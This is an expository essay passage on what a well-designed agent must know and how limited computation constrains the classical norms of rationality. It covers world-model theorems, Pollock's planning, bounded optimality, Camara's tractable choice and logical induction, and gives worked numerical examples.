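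In an early example, a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a gambler can bet any share of their money on heads at even odds, as often as they like. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth but carries a 99.4 per cent chance of losing it all within ten tosses. A gambler who bets 20 per cent of their money each time gains about 2 per cent a toss in the long run, and will almost certainly overtake anyone who always bets a different share. This gambler acts as if their utility were the logarithm of their wealth. So success can require a particular utility function, but here only because success means long-run growth from repeated bets. The theorems below are mostly about what an agent must know.

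### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They concluded that making a model was necessary, whereas engineers had thought of it as one option among several.

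Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a heater is sometimes on high and sometimes on low on equally cold days. If the two settings produce different temperatures, keeping to one of them would make the temperature more predictable. If they produce the same temperature, the variation is unnecessary complexity. A regulator that is both successful and simple therefore always responds to the same conditions in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system. But as Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), the rule could be to do the same thing in all conditions. For example, a heater that is always on low follows such a rule without containing a model of the weather.

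Others have made similar complaints. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model is so broad that it covers systems that use no model. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), critics also find the definition of "goodness" too loose. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth writes that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics.

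Wentworth's repaired version makes the regulator's job harder by requiring it to store what it learns about the system, in as little memory as possible, before it finds out which task it has to do. A doctor, for example, might see a patient's test results today and have to advise on any of a hundred different decisions next week. When the possible tasks are varied enough, the doctor needs to remember two sets of results as different if and only if they imply different probabilities for the possible illnesses. The most compact memory that allows the best performance is therefore equivalent to a record of those probabilities, although the doctor could write it in any code.

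Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently as new readings come in. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and the room is always between 19 and 22 when the heater is on. An observer can treat the heater's being on as a belief that the room is between 19 and 22. But the observer chooses the goal and supplies the content of the beliefs, using knowledge of how the environment behaves. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense, though it has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Since the theorem covers a doorstop as well as a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, it doesn't show that a builder must give a regulator anything like a detective's knowledge.

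### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring success at many goals instead of one. Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states, always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

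The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal may include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine, which takes a series of successful steps, or find an engineer and alert her. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. This condition limits the agent's regret, the gap between how well it does and how well the best possible policy would do. It does not require the agent's preferences to be complete or transitive.

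Suppose an engineer wants to find out what such a robot has learnt about a stiff door. She gives it a goal with two alternatives. It can press a blue button and then push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most six times. Or it can press a red button and then push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than six times. The first action commits the robot to one alternative, so to do well it must pick the likelier one. The engineer then repeats the question with other numbers in place of six. If each push really has a 70 per cent chance of opening the door, the chances are:

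| Number in the goal | Door opens at most this often | Door opens more often | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

A perfect robot switches from red to blue at seven, which matches the door's true chance of opening, seven out of ten. A less capable robot may switch at a different number, but only a nearby one. If it has to achieve only half the best possible chance of success, it can switch at six, seven or eight. It can't switch at five, because that would give it a 15 per cent chance of success when 85 per cent was possible.

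In general, if the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For the door, if δ is 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 15 percentage points with 10 pushes and 5 points with 100. With 1,000 pushes, the error is at most 5 points even for a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. An agent that is any good at very long tasks must therefore have learnt a great deal about its world.

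A capable agent may still contain no information about rare events. If one push in a thousand breaks the door, a perfect robot will make the same choices about 100 pushes as it would if the door never broke.

Agents with only one-step goals need no world model. A robot that only has to open a door with its next push must know which door is most likely to open, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect behaviour on such goals puts no limits on any single transition probability.

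An agent with one long-term goal is an intermediate case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from the fact that any given policy is best in only a small share of possible environments, so the best policy carries some information about which environment the agent is in. It cannot carry much, because with ten states and two actions, a policy that assigns one action to each state makes only ten choices between two options, whereas a full world model needs 180 independent probabilities.

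An agent needs to know more if the world itself may change. Suppose a bell and a lamp in a house always go on together because one sets off the other. While that stays true, an agent can pursue any goal in the house without knowing which sets off the other. But if someone might disconnect the bell, the agent needs to know. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that agents which do well under enough changes of this kind must have learnt what causes what. Levine contrasts such agents with a thermostat, which holds its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

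Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learnt to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal is stricter than necessary, at least in small worlds.

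### Random choices and hidden states

The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do, as long as they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. An agent required to achieve only half that rate could toss a fair coin to choose between the buttons every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The estimates for agents that choose at random are less precise. For the door, with 100 pushes and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points instead of 5.

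Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An engineer could ask the robot to choose between the goal of the door opening several times in a row and the goal of it staying shut on a single try. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, it has a 34 per cent chance of opening three times in a row, a 24 per cent chance of opening four times in a row, and a 30 per cent chance of staying shut on a single try. A perfect robot will therefore choose the run of openings when it is three long, but not when it is four long. From these two choices, the engineer can work out that the door's chance of opening is between 68 and 72 per cent.

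The theorem also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in, but the goals still refer to the true states, which makes this extension less impressive. A robot in complete darkness would have to make the door open more than six times in ten pushes without being able to tell when it had reached the door. It can do this as well as any other agent by pressing the right button and then moving at random, since it has no deadline and will eventually push the door ten times. It needs to know the probability only for its first choice, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the probabilities at all.

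### What an agent must remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) handles hidden states more naturally, by having the agent bet on what it will observe. Each test specifies a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets for or against that result. It may choose at random, and it has to do well only on average. If a result has an 80 per cent chance, an agent that bets against it one time in ten wins 74 per cent of its bets instead of 80, a regret of 7.5 per cent (6/80). If the result has a 51 per cent chance, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of only about 4 per cent. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually bet on the likelier outcome, except where the chances are nearly even.

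Low regret can require memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end has an 80 per cent chance of opening in one and a 20 per cent chance in the other. An agent that has forgotten how it got there must bet the same way in both, so its average regret over the two is 37.5 per cent however it bets. If an agent has lower average regret, its memory must differ between the corridors.

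At even odds, the agent will bet on the door whether the chance is 60 per cent or 90, but its choices between that bet and lotteries with known chances reveal how likely it takes the result to be. If it prefers the bet on the door to a 65 per cent lottery but prefers a 75 per cent lottery to the bet, it is acting on a chance between the two. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, Nayebi's bound puts the typical error at 5 percentage points or less.

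Two further results depend on how the tests are grouped. If the tests come in blocks, for example some about doors and some about the weather, then low regret overall requires the memory to keep the important distinctions within every block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, though a single network without separate modules could keep all the distinctions. In the other result, a hidden condition reverses the right answer. For example, if a road is usually clear at five o'clock in the school holidays and blocked in term time, an agent that often has to bet on it must keep track of whether it is term time to keep its regret low. Nayebi compares the function of such lasting internal variables to that of emotions, but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

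*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for agents that act instead of betting. Suppose a robot works in two buildings without being told which one it is in. Both have a junction that looks the same, but the robot must turn left in one and right in the other. If it does well enough in both, its memory on reaching the junction must differ between them. Yamin and colleagues don't assume that the robot updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. If the same turn works in both buildings, the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. Even when it does need to, its memory may not contain enough to work out each building's layout, unless it can also estimate how well it would do at extra goals that test its predictions one step at a time.

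### How much depends on the goals

In all these results, what an agent must know depends on its tasks, which come from the specification. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Few owners would give a robot a goal such as making a door open more than 60 times in 100 pushes. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of goals would also suffice, which is plausible, but a builder whose robot only delivers parcels cannot assume that delivery goals are among them.

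The goals in these proofs also require the agent to commit itself before it has tried anything. A robot that started out knowing nothing and pushed the door a few times before deciding would fail them, though it might do ordinary work very well. Once it had learnt enough, the theorems would apply to it. They show what an agent must already know to succeed the first time, but not how much knowledge a builder should put in at the start.

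Perhaps no imperfect agent can meet the standard at every depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that look only at the present state and the goal. For any δ below 1 that the builder allows, some goal is deep enough that the agent misses the standard. This happens because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that is 99 per cent as good as the best at a single step is only 37 per cent as good at a hundred such steps in a row. Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. An agent that books trips online, for example, might know exactly what the login button does but have a poor idea of the rest of the site. Their procedure compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that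 probability.

Working out what an agent knows from its behaviour also requires knowing what it wants. In Levine's example, an agent with a known utility function chooses between two treatments. If its utilities were unknown, we couldn't tell whether it picked the first treatment because it thought that one more likely to work or because it disliked the side effects of the second. The theorems avoid this problem by giving the agent a goal and assuming that it does nearly as well as possible. A robot that loved repairing machines, and tried to repair one even when it was much more likely to find an engineer, would not meet this standard.

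### Information an agent contains and information it uses

Richens and colleagues have proved that an agent's policy encodes a world model. They add that the agent might not use this model, for example to plan. Suppose a driver owns a book that gives the best route between any two towns in the country. A patient reader could draw a rough map from the book, but the driver just looks up the right page and follows the directions.

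This design is implausible for an agent that can pursue every goal, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no agent could store an answer to each. As with Pollock's ranking of situations, the agent would have to calculate its answers from something shorter, and a world model is the obvious candidate. But the proofs use only a small selection of goals. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and about a hundred questions on each would require 200,000 stored answers, which any computer could hold. An agent with this list and some way of moving between states could answer the engineer's questions perfectly but fail at every other task.

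One has to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses its information. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with research that does this. Researchers find a pattern of activity in a neural network that corresponds, for example, to the position on a game board. They then alter the pattern and check whether the network's next move suits the altered position. If it does, the network was using the information to choose its moves.

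Even if the agent never uses it, a world model of this kind is more than the beliefs that an observer can attribute to a doorstop. The engineer can recover it from the robot's choices alone, without knowing how the door behaves. It also has to be accurate, whereas the beliefs that a representation theorem like Savage's assigns to an agent do not. The world-model theorems give a builder good reason to think that a versatile agent must contain accurate information about what its actions do, but they do not show that it must have beliefs in Pollock's sense, which are beliefs that the agent reasons from and can take back.

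### Coherence and utility

Accurate information is also roughly coherent, because the true probabilities obey the rules of probability and good estimates are close to them. But a competent agent can still break these rules. The robot that has to achieve only half the best possible success rate is an example. If the engineer asks it separately about the door opening and staying shut, then in ten pushes it may switch buttons at eight for openings and at four for failures. Its choices then imply an 80 per cent chance that the door opens and a 40 per cent chance that it stays shut, which add up to 120 per cent, like the forecaster's two figures for rain. The excess shrinks as the robot gets better or masters deeper goals.

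Coherence is therefore a by-product of accuracy. A Dutch book argument rules out the robot's 120 per cent but not an agent that is certain the door will never open, as long as its other beliefs are consistent with that. Yet the robot is a much better design when judged by performance.

The theorems give less support to the norms for preference. Every goal in them is pass or fail and is set by someone else, so the agent never has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. A robot could do perfectly at each goal and still, when left to itself, have circular preferences about which room to clean. On any single goal, a perfect agent acts as if success had a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, but only because the theorems measure performance by the chance of success. An agent that sets its own goals, as Pollock's does, also has to choose between them, and the theorems don't constrain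 that choice.

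## What limited computation rules out and what it leaves

The theorems about sure loss and world models leave out the computation that thinking requires. The design argument has to include it, because its second premise is that logic and limited resources rule out most designs. So far these limits have counted against unusual designs, such as an agent that stores a ranking of every possible situation. They also count against any agent that obeys the classical norms in full. If no machine can satisfy a norm, the argument can support at most a weaker one.

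### Consistency and consequences

Philosophers have often described a rational agent as one that believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, objects that every real agent has limited memory and time, while a single belief has infinitely many consequences. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or pigs can fly", and further alternatives can be added without end. Most of these consequences are too long to state in a lifetime, and even an agent that used the whole galaxy's resources until the end of the universe could not believe them all.

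Even a norm that required an agent to draw only the consequences that seem useful to it would be too demanding. For more than two hundred years, people who accepted the axioms of arithmetic wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) followed from them. They could not find out, and nobody concluded that they didn't really accept the axioms.

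Full consistency is out of reach too. Church's theorem rules out a general test for it in the logic of "all" and "some". In a simpler logic, which only joins statements with "and", "or" and "not", a general test exists but may take too long. The obvious method tries every combination of true and false. With 150 simple statements there are 2^150 combinations, and a machine that tried a billion billion a second could need more than three billion times the age of the universe. Better programs often settle much larger cases in seconds, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

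Cherniak thinks it would be irrational even to aim for perfect consistency, because an agent nearly always has something better to do. He proposes that an agent ought to make the inferences that are sound, feasible, and look useful given its beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman lives below a dam, believes that the dam will break if it rains, and sees that it is raining. She should conclude that the dam will break rather than spend time on valid but useless inferences, such as "it is raining and it is raining".

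This norm varies with the agent, since a faster machine can make more inferences and so ought to make more. The norm also can't require an agent to work out which inferences are useful before it makes any, because working that out would itself take inferences. Cherniak concludes that habits and built-in mechanisms must select most of the inferences an agent makes, much as Pollock's fast routines do.

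Some inconsistency may even be a side effect of good design. Cherniak points out that people recall different beliefs in different situations, and so miss conflicts between beliefs they never consider together. A builder might choose this arrangement because it leaves far fewer pairs of beliefs to check for conflicts. An agent with 100,000 beliefs would have to check about five billion pairs, but only 190 if it checked just the 20 beliefs it was using at the moment.

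### Exact probabilities

Coherent degrees of belief are just as demanding, because a coherent agent must give probability zero to whatever is impossible. Suppose a host has a list of requirements for a party, each with three alternatives, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". The problem called 3-SAT is to decide whether any guest list meets all such requirements. Now suppose the host invites each guest or not by tossing a fair coin. Every possible guest list has some chance of coming up, so the probability of meeting every requirement is above zero if and only if a suitable list exists. A program that could always calculate such probabilities quickly could also always solve 3-SAT quickly.

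The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation is intractable, in this sense, for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show which events directly depend on which others, together with the probabilities. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for roughly estimating how likely something is given some evidence. Both results concern networks in general. Many particular networks are easy to calculate with, such as those in which no two events are linked by more than one path, and a builder can often use one of these as a simplified model. The model will be coherent but may leave out connections that matter.

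Both results assume that P ≠ NP. Computer scientists count a method as quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If P ≠ NP, no method solves every case of 3-SAT quickly in this sense. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

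A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of guests. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation the same month. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. Cooper's theorem and Dagum and Luby's are unaffected because they need only P ≠ NP, and Church's theorem needs no conjecture.

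### Plans without a best one

Even an agent that could calculate every probability would have trouble deciding what to compare. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock imagines an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Taking the gold alone is worth 10, taking the silver alone is worth 8, and taking both at once is worth only 15 because the load might damage the truck's springs. Taking both is the best single action, but if there is time for two trips, moving the metals separately is worth 18. The agent should then take only the gold on its first trip, because doing so is part of a good plan.

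A defender of expected utility can reply that the agent should compare plans instead of actions. Pollock agrees that it should choose plans, but he argues that there is usually no best one. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office 1, which is worth 10, or to office 2, which is worth 8, and only one delivery is needed. Recharging the battery is worth 5, so delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which is more than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but a longer plan that includes delivering to office 2 will be worth even more. If a plan were acceptable only when no rival was worth more, the robot could never adopt any plan.

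One could avoid this by comparing only plans that cover the agent's whole life, since nobody can extend those. Pollock answers that such a plan would need instructions for every situation that might arise, and there are far too many of those. One of his own examples shows that this answer is weaker than it looks. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table and a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2, and the agent earns $100 if a robot arm then removes the block. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes it can pay $1 to look at the table.

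By Pollock's count, the agent could end up in more than 10^744 different states of knowledge. Yet everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. The first push of any button is worth 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average, while a second push of the same button is worth only $2.50. Pollock's point was partly that the planning programs of the time could not find this plan, and he is surely right that most real-world problems are less tidy. But the example shows that an enormous number of possible situations does not by itself put the best plan out of reach.

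There may also be no best plan. In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), Pollock imagined an immortal with a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Whichever day she drinks it, the next would have been better. An agent with a limited life and a limited number of possible actions does not have this problem, because it has only finitely many whole-life plans and at least one of them must be the best. For such agents, the case against optimal plans depends on how hard they are to find.

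Pollock instead has the agent merge all the plans it has adopted into one master plan. Thirty plans of ten steps each make a master plan with 300 instructions, which is much smaller than a plan for every situation. In *Locally Global Planning*, Pollock (2000) proposes that the agent judge a new plan by how much it adds to the value of the master plan. Recharging the battery may look valuable on its own, but it adds little if the agent already plans to replace the battery tomorrow. The agent adopts changes that raise the master plan's expected value and keeps looking for more. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) describes this as "a non-terminating process without a precise target".

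On this account, the agent still compares two master plans by their expected utility, but it no longer has to find the plan with the highest expected utility, and it has no guarantee of coming close. Suppose the agent plans to drive to a meeting, but taking the train would be better. Buying a ticket is a waste if it still drives, and leaving early for the station is a waste without a ticket, so the agent will find the improvement only if it considers both changes together. When an improvement requires more changes at once, the agent has more combinations to search, and it may keep a poor plan forever.

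### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon had earlier proposed that agents satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and each viewing costs 2. If she takes the first flat worth at least 80, she will need five viewings on average, at a cost of 10, and the flat she takes will be worth 90 on average. Her average net gain is 80, and no other aspiration level does better.

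Her choices can look inconsistent. She takes a flat worth 85 if she sees it before one worth 95, but takes the one worth 95 if she sees that first. Once we count the cost of viewings, though, an agent that maximises expected utility would choose the same way. Satisficing conflicts with the classical norms only when the agent cannot work out the best aspiration level. She needed to know how the values of flats were distributed to arrive at the figure of 80. Without that knowledge she could investigate, but then she would have to decide how long to investigate, how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Cherniak cites this regress as an objection to the idea that an agent can solve the problem by including the time and effort of thinking in what it maximises.

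### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by having the designer do the optimising. A perfectly rational agent would respond to everything it observes with the best possible action. Often no program can do this in time. A chess program could in principle search to the end of the game and find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, and it would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of actions. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that the machine will have to work in environment E. Let V(l, M, E) be how well program l does on M in E, including the effects of any delay. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

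l* = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ p(E) V(l, M, E),

which means that no other program for that machine has a higher average value across the environments. At least one such program always exists if the machine has a finite memory. The probabilities of the environments come from the designer, and so does the measure of success, which need not appear anywhere inside the agent.

One of their examples concerns a machine that has to act before a deadline, which is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. It has three rules for choosing an action. One takes 2 seconds and yields an action worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the deadline comes before any rule has finished, the machine gets nothing. The average values of some programs are:

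| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| All three, fastest first | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The rule that gives the best answers is not the best one to install, because it so often finishes too late.

A bounded-optimal program can also break a classical norm. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win a race, and a machine can store only one decimal digit for each horse's chance. There are 1,000 possible programs, one for each set of three digits. The designer wants the stored figures to be accurate and measures error as the sum of the squared differences between the figures and the true chances. The best program stores 0.3 for each horse, with an error of about 0.003. But these figures add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so they break the rules of probability.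 The best coherent program stores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and its error is twice as large.

If a bookmaker could trade with the incoherent program at those prices, he could buy a £1 ticket on each horse for 90p in total and be sure of collecting £1. The coherent program is not exposed to a sure loss. But a bookmaker who knew the true chances would do better against the coherent program. He would buy the two tickets priced at 30p and sell the one priced at 40p, gaining about 13p on average, compared with 10p against the incoherent program. Which program is better therefore depends on who will trade with the machine. It also depends on how much the machine can compute and store. A machine with room to do a division could store three equal digits and rescale them to a third each. Storing more digits would also help, although three prices of 0.33 still add up to only 0.99.

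Bounded optimality replaces an impossible standard with one that some program is certain to meet, but it doesn't identify that program. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold about 2^67,000,000 programs, and say they don't yet know which one plays the best chess. The designer has more time to find a good program than the machine has to choose each move, and has to do so only once. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would match the best program running on the original machine.

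### Many decisions at once

An agent with many decisions to make can save effort by considering each one separately, which economists call choice bracketing. Camara proves that an agent which chooses quickly and satisfies the axioms of expected utility must do something of this kind. The agent faces a menu of n separate decisions, whose results may depend on the same events. Its choices are tractable if the time they take grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. Suppose the agent chooses tractably, maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function, and doesn't care which decision a given gain comes from. If P ≠ NP, its utility function must be a sum with a separate term for each decision, so it chooses as if it considered each decision by itself.

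The proof shows that an agent with any other utility function of this kind could solve a version of the host's problem in which each requirement has two alternatives and the task is to meet as many as possible. Suppose the agent's utility is the largest single prize it wins. For each guest, it chooses between a ticket for inviting them and a ticket for leaving them out. Someone then picks a requirement at random, and each chosen ticket pays 1 if inviting or leaving out that guest meets the requirement. The agent's expected utility is the share of requirements that its guest list meets, so an agent that always maximised it would always find the best list.

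This restriction is severe. It rules out the utility function of an investor who is averse to risk and cares only about her total income, since the value to her of another £1,000 depends on how her other investments turn out. If P ≠ NP, she cannot always maximise expected utility in a reasonable time. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020) gives the example of an insurer that must accept or reject a contract with each of its clients, and whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. The gambler who bets for long-run growth has the same utility function, and would face the same difficulty if there were many bets to place at once.

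If the agent doesn't treat its decisions alike, it can allow for some connections between them. Someone deciding where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat can first plan the purchases for each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. It works quickly as long as the decisions do not form large groups in which everything is connected, directly or indirectly, with everything else. He also argues that no quick method can handle larger groups, but that part of his argument assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis:

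| Camara's result | What it assumes | Standing since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If decisions are interchangeable, a quick agent that satisfies the axioms must consider each separately | P ≠ NP | Keeps its support |
| If they are not, connected groups can grow no faster than the logarithm of n | Exponential Time Hypothesis, for programs with stored advice | Has lost its support |
| Breaking the axioms can secure a much larger share of the best result | 3-SAT has no quick solution, even with stored advice | Keeps its support |

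A weaker limit on connected groups still holds. A corollary in Camara's paper shows that if 3-SAT has no quick solution even with advice, the groups cannot grow as fast as any fixed power of n, such as its square root. "Advice" is a limited amount of information worked out beforehand for each problem size. The weaker limit is also enough to prove the result about breaking the axioms, although the published proof uses the logarithmic limit at one step.

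That conclusion is the most direct challenge to the classical norms. An example adapted from Camara's proof shows how it arises. Someone will draw one ball from 100 numbered balls, and the agent has 98 choices. In the first, it chooses between a bet that pays £1 if ball 1 is drawn and a bet that pays £1 if ball 99 or 100 is drawn. The second choice replaces ball 1 with ball 2, and so on up to ball 98. The agent aims to maximise the expected square root of its total winnings.

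An agent that considers each choice separately always bets on balls 99 and 100, because that gives twice the chance of winning. It has a 2 per cent chance of £98, so it scores 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. The best policy is to bet on balls 99 and 100 once and spread the other bets over 97 different balls, which gives a 99 per cent chance of £1 and a score of 0.99. The agent satisfies all the axioms, since it maximises expected winnings in pounds, but it doesn't do what its designer wanted. With 9,998 choices and 10,000 balls, it would achieve about a fiftieth of the best score.

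Camara proves that, for aims like this one, every quick method of choosing that satisfies the axioms can guarantee only a share of the best result that falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. A simple method that breaks the axioms always achieves at least half of the best result. The agent makes its decisions in order, takes into account what it has already chosen, and assumes that it will gain nothing from later decisions. In the example, it bets on balls 99 and 100 the first time. After that, another bet on them would add only about 0.008 to its score, while a bet on a new ball adds 0.01, so it spreads its remaining bets across new balls and achieves the best possible result. This method violates continuity because it gives each decision absolute priority over later ones, as in dictionary order.

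An agent can combine the two methods by working out both answers and taking the better one. By the designer's measure, it then never does worse on any menu than the agent that satisfies the axioms, and on some menus it does far better. Doing both calculations takes longer. Camara's definition of a reasonable time ignores this, but the extra time might matter on a machine with a fixed deadline. The result is therefore about how methods compare as problems grow, and it doesn't show that a particular machine with a handful of decisions should break the axioms.

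One might also object that an agent could choose correctly nearly always and fail only on a few very hard menus. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a method that takes a minute for 99 per cent of problems and a year for the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and settle for something worse if it had no answer by then. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but points out that it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. The objection therefore supports relaxing the norm, and also suggests that a good design might break it only rarely.

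### Coherence in the long run

A computer program can provably meet a weaker norm for beliefs. A Dutch book argument imagines a bookmaker who sees every logical connection between the agent's beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) replaces him with traders who also have limited computing power. Each day a reasoner sets prices between £0 and £1 for tickets on logical and mathematical statements, many of them not yet proved or disproved. A ticket is worth £1 if its statement is true. Meanwhile a separate program proves more and more theorems.

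A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. It exploits the reasoner if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The norm is that no trader should be able to exploit the reasoner. Suppose the reasoner kept setting prices for a statement and its negation that added up to £1.10. A trader could sell it one ticket on each every day and gain 10p a day for ever. The reasoner can make this mistake for a while and still satisfy the norm, but it must eventually stop.

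Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that satisfies the norm. It runs through a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the traders together cannot make a significant profit. They prove that the prices of any reasoner that satisfies the norm settle in the long run on values that obey the rules of probability. Such a reasoner can also recognise a pattern before it has proofs. If a quick program writes out an endless series of true theorems, the reasoner's prices for them approach £1, even if each would take a very long time to prove. If no quick method predicts a far-off digit of π better than chance, the reasoner's price for "this digit is a 7" will tend to be about 10p.

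These theorems show that a reasoner can improve towards coherence without first knowing all of logic, and they do not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. But the program is far too slow for practical use, and the norm sets no deadline for correcting any mistake. An agent that will run for only a thousand days could set any prices without violating the norm, because it applies only over an endless future. The old defence of expected utility by appeal to the long run had the same weakness. A builder would also need a norm for the near future, and the choice of one would again depend on the machine and its work.

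### Whether coming closer helps

One can accept all these limits and still regard the classical norms as a target worth approaching, even if it can't be reached. The philosopher Julia Staffel defends a view of this kind in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), arguing that people with incoherent degrees of belief benefit from making them less incoherent, provided they do it in the right way.

The proviso is important, as the forecaster who was 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain can illustrate. Her error is the sum of the squared differences between her degrees of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 for what happens and 0 for what does not. There are many ways for her to become coherent:

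| Rain | No rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Only the move to 50 per cent each, which is the smallest change that makes her coherent, reduces her error whatever the weather. The other two could leave her much worse off. So becoming coherent is certain to help if she makes the smallest change needed, but otherwise it may help or hurt.

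The direct route is easy to find with two beliefs, but with hundreds of connected beliefs an agent would first have to work out which combinations could be true together, which is the host's problem again. A particular machine may also be unable to take the route. The machine that stored a single digit for each horse could become coherent only by changing one of its figures to 0.4, which made it less accurate.

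Coming closer to one norm can also do harm while an agent still violates another. Suppose an agent has two contradictory beliefs and hasn't noticed. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent drew more of the consequences of its beliefs, it would come closer to the ideal of believing everything that follows from them, but it would also fill its memory with falsehoods. Pollock's scientist, who knows that her theory conflicts with something else she believes, is wise to leave many of the consequences undrawn. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved more generally that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

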